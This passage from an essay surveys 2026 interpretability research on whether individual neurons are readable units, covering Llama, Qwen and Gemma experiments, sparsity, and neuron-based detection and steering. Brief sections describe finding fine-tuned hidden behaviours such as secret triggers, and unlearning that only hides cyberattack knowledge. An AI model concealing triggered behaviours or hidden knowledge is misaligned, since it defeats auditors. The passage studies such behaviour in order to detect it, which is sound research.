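They also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which had used 30 million learned latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of this kind about various cities. For the Dallas question, they kept 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, not counting 12 they excluded by hand. Using automatic descriptions of the model's neurons from an earlier project, they picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match groups Anthropic had found: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

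The neurons fit their group labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except the "state" group changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the five groups' supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in layer 23 was described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling that neuron's activation alone, between zero and twice its normal value, could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

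The single neuron is the strongest evidence because it had the same effect across many questions. The six groups are weaker evidence because the researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons for having descriptions that made sense, and chose one factor for each group from a wide range. However, they found the same intermediate step, from city to state, in a different model and without training any new parts.

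### Were the early examples misread?

Nick Cammarata drew a much broader conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata had worked on *Zoom In* and on the curve circuits, and now works at Goodfire, where other researchers had published adversarial parameter decomposition a few months earlier. The essay, which Cammarata describes as informal and as a working hypothesis, proposes that a network's own neurons are its readable parts and that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition.

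The central case is InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had traced the first circuits. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and superposition became the usual explanation. Cammarata blames weak tools for visualising neurons and an architecture that overfilled the later layers. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later architectural improvements, and could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer.

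Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, smaller versions should have more neurons that mix unrelated features. He reports that their neurons instead covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. This is the essay's best evidence because the two explanations predict different results.

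The essay also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019, had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from the dog neurons. Cammarata now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across unrelated neurons and later recovers it.

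These findings weaken the case that superposition explains one well-known network, but they don't show that superposition is uncommon in general. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks used superposition only when features were rare enough, and an image classifier's features may not be. The original architecture's deep layers are also still messy when Cammarata retrains it, although he finds that even the least readable neurons broaden their responses to reasonable, related features.

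Other studies of image models favoured learned directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder to understand. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with dictionary features in experiments with 481 people and two image models. People found the dictionary features easier to interpret. On Cammarata's account, the architecture or the visualisation tools could explain such results. Testing this would require repeating the comparisons on his retrained networks.

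### One main job per pole

The essay's most quoted figures are about language models. With SiLU as the nonlinear function, a neuron in a gated MLP computes

activation = SiLU(gate reading) · (second reading).

If the gate reading is 3, SiLU gives 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 when the second reading is 2, and −5.7 when it is −2. So a neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

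Studies from 2023 reported much lower figures. In a one-layer model, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models, tools and scoring rules have changed since, so the difference doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become.

Whether a neuron is a mixture depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most of the remaining apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These steps make sense to someone who has followed the training, but anyone who used the finished neuron to detect home repairs would also get unrelated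 words that contain "iy".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on several choices, including how far down to count weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the time. He thinks including such activations mostly adds related topics. In a few small samples of strong activations, he estimated that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures. Some neurons appeared to have a second function because of a flaw in the tool, which looked only at the preceding text. The Titanic neuron often seemed to have an unrelated function when it was detecting that "boat" came next.

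### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, followed in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total in each layer.

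For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest, but a percentage of the loss is hard to interpret by itself. A small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of training, as it did for adversarial parameter decomposition.

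The researchers next traced which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later neurons use it, because a neuron that responds to several kinds of text may still have one role. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", each representing one role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that had much larger effects than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

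AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used only the description in three tests.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accurate against random text |
| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage |
| Synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

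The simulation test first ablates the neuron, which raises the model's loss. The researchers then substitute the predicted activations and measure how much of the added loss disappears, as a share of the most that could disappear. This is a more demanding test than asking whether a description sounds right, because the predicted activations have to reduce the loss. But the test covers only strong activations and the loss added by ablating one neuron, so it doesn't show how errors would add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

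Even a rough description of a neuron can get a high detection score, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates that neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is strongly active. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. A monitor built on the description would need to be far more accurate or have another check.

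The analysis of modes also includes random-direction baselines, a control in the spirit of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A random direction mixes many neurons, so it has no special place in the model's computation. If the same tools could sort its activations into a few describable roles, the modes would reflect the tools and not the neurons. But random directions are a weak alternative to neurons, and a comparison with latents or with components of the weights, in the same model and with the same agents, would be better evidence of which units are best.

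### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as at what activates it. The post is one of two from Anthropic's programme for research fellows that appeared on 23 November. In their example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for two unrelated subjects, the John the Ripper password cracker and the Gospel of John, and adds the name "John" in both cases. The automatic description of this neuron covered only what activates it and didn't mention "John".

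A neuron's output is simpler than its input, because the neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so only the vector's size and sign can change. To interpret these vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages derivatives over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer. This map translates a vector into concepts, though imperfectly. In October, Anthropic described an improved version of the lens and explained that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average.

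The post answers three objections to neurons:

- **Unrelated meanings:** a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases the researchers sampled.
- **Changes between layers:** when they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- **Facts spread over many neurons:** making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

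The 1% figure is compatible with the older findings of polysemanticity because it measures something different. Earlier studies looked at how many kinds of input activate a neuron. The "John" neuron fails that test, though it passes the one behind the 1% figure. Which test matters depends on the purpose. "Adds John" is a useful description for predicting the model's next word, but the neuron would be a poor choice for detecting discussions of password cracking because it also responds to questions about the Bible.

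The second result makes it easier to follow a concept from layer to layer, because neurons that write in a shared set of directions don't have to be matched. SAEs trained on different layers have separate dictionaries, which researchers have to match up.

The post concedes part of the original objection in the case of facts. If a fact depends on many neurons, no single neuron stores it, even if each one is readable. This is also why parameter decomposition lets a component span many neurons. Shone and Dunlap's result shows that researchers can understand such a group by reading its neurons, but they would still have to find the group.

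### Neurons as detectors and controls

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons in practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each task based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens readings. Neither method involved any training or labelled examples.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had also done worse than trained classifiers in earlier detection benchmarks. For steering, where the researchers add a neuron's output vector to change the model's behaviour, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

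The second half of the post is closer to the task for which SAE latents seemed most useful, which is finding things nobody has labelled. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model, such as responses to a secret trigger. The comparison is simple because fine-tuning changes the neurons' weights but keeps the same neurons, whereas an SAE trained on the original model might not fit the fine-tuned one.

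They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. These results are useful whether or not neurons are the model's true parts, just as the SHIFT experiment with SAE latents was useful.

### Larger models need more neurons

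All the sparsity figures in Goodfire's technical paper came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November, measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It reversed Goodfire's question by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counting how many neurons each model had to keep for every token.

The required share of neurons fell as the models got larger in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of required neurons still rose, because the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

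| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The dense models were much less sparse than the one Goodfire had tested. Even the largest Gemma model needed more than a fifth of its neurons, so removing the weakest 92.2% would have raised its loss by more than 2.9%. Cammarata's estimate of 90% came from a dense model, Qwen3-32B, while the sparsity figure came from a mixture-of-experts model, so neither result can be assumed to hold for the other model.

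Goodfire's figure also leaves out the shared expert, which each layer has in addition to the experts that the router selects. It processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the proportion of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the proportion needed to stay within the 2.9% limit to 12%. Even with the shared expert counted, the model is still sparser than the dense ones.

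The router may make expert neurons look more selective. A neuron looks selective if its strongest activations fall on few different tokens, and an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, in place of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

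The requirement of 286,000 neurons is compatible with the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed, because it covers nearly everything the model does to predict the next token in ordinary text. Their 200 neurons cover a single choice, such as between "is" and "are", in sentences built from a template. The ablated neurons also keep their average values, so the circuit doesn't have to explain what the sentences have in common. Neurons may therefore be manageable for explaining one decision, but a full account of a large model's predictions would involve more of them than anyone could read individually.

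The study doesn't test Cammarata's claim about jobs either, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had a single clear job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% estimate. The post includes a request for corrections, particularly from Goodfire, but had drawn no public reply by early December.

### Which texts and which activations

Two weeks earlier, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, had raised a different objection. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has seen, so results on familiar text may say little about the cases that matter most. The post asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. It proposes five kinds of text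 for further tests:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- strings of random words
- unusual tokens or sequences that make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents to which training has given special weight
- attempts to bypass the model's safeguards

Goodfire had not publicly replied to this post by early December either. The objection is a request for evidence, and it doesn't show that neurons become unreadable on such text. Earlier research cited by Shone and Dunlap gives some reason for concern, because it found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Their own work on hidden triggers provides some of that evidence, though the models' hidden behaviours came from deliberate fine-tuning. The objection also applies to learned latents, perhaps more strongly, since the training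 data also determine what those latents are.

Average loss on ordinary text can also hide serious damage to a particular ability. If a 2.9% rise in average loss came entirely from 5% of the tokens, and those tokens started with average loss, their loss would rise by 58%.

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) studied "Wasserstein neurons", a small group whose outputs are distributed very differently from a bell curve and which respond very differently to similar inputs. When a neuron's input to the nonlinearity is negative, functions such as SiLU return a small negative number, never below −0.28. Although these outputs are small, setting only the negative inputs of a few Wasserstein neurons to zero sharply reduced the model's scores on two tests of grammar.

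As a control, *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* applied the same intervention to many more ordinary neurons, enough to damage the model's general predictions equally. The model's grammar remained largely intact, but its scores on other kinds of test fell further than they had with the Wasserstein neurons. The paper therefore treats the loss of grammar as a specific effect rather than a symptom of general damage.

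This doesn't establish that Goodfire's procedure removes the same activations. A small output from SiLU can still produce a large activation if the second reading is large enough. But the technical paper discusses restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where two negative readings multiply to a small positive number. That suggests the strongest activations alone don't preserve everything the model can do. Tigges and colleagues also found that their descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. If weak activations matter for grammar or reasoning, the descriptions are least reliable for a part of the computation that the model needs.

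### Readable parts and the best parts

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one main job, neurons may not be the best way to divide a model. The rows of the matrix W in the first section were readable too, but A and B gave shorter explanations. Likewise, a thousand readable neurons might work together as one mechanism, and an explanation that listed them all would be accurate but much longer than necessary.

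To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare neurons and learned parts on the same model at the same loss, and few have done so. Neurons matched SAE latents in Arora and colleagues' circuits. In the earlier comparison on Gemma 3 4B, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but with the help of a trained linear map, so the best result combined the two approaches.

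The August article about interference weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread still assumed that neurons are polysemantic, but these misleading connections remain even if neurons turn out to be readable. Llama 3.1 8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, so its 8 billion parameters can't set every connection independently. Arora and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring connections on particular inputs, but the connections they find describe only those inputs.

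None of this work divides attention into parts. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns when they trace a circuit, which leaves the same gap as in the first attribution graphs. In the small transformer from the first section, attention accounts for a third of the layers' weights. A head has no obvious equivalent of a neuron, because its query, key and value vectors can be rotated without changing what it computes, though some position codes restrict the rotations. Some of the attention components found by parameter decomposition also span several heads. Researchers who use neurons for the MLP layers will therefore still need whole heads, or learned parts, for attention.
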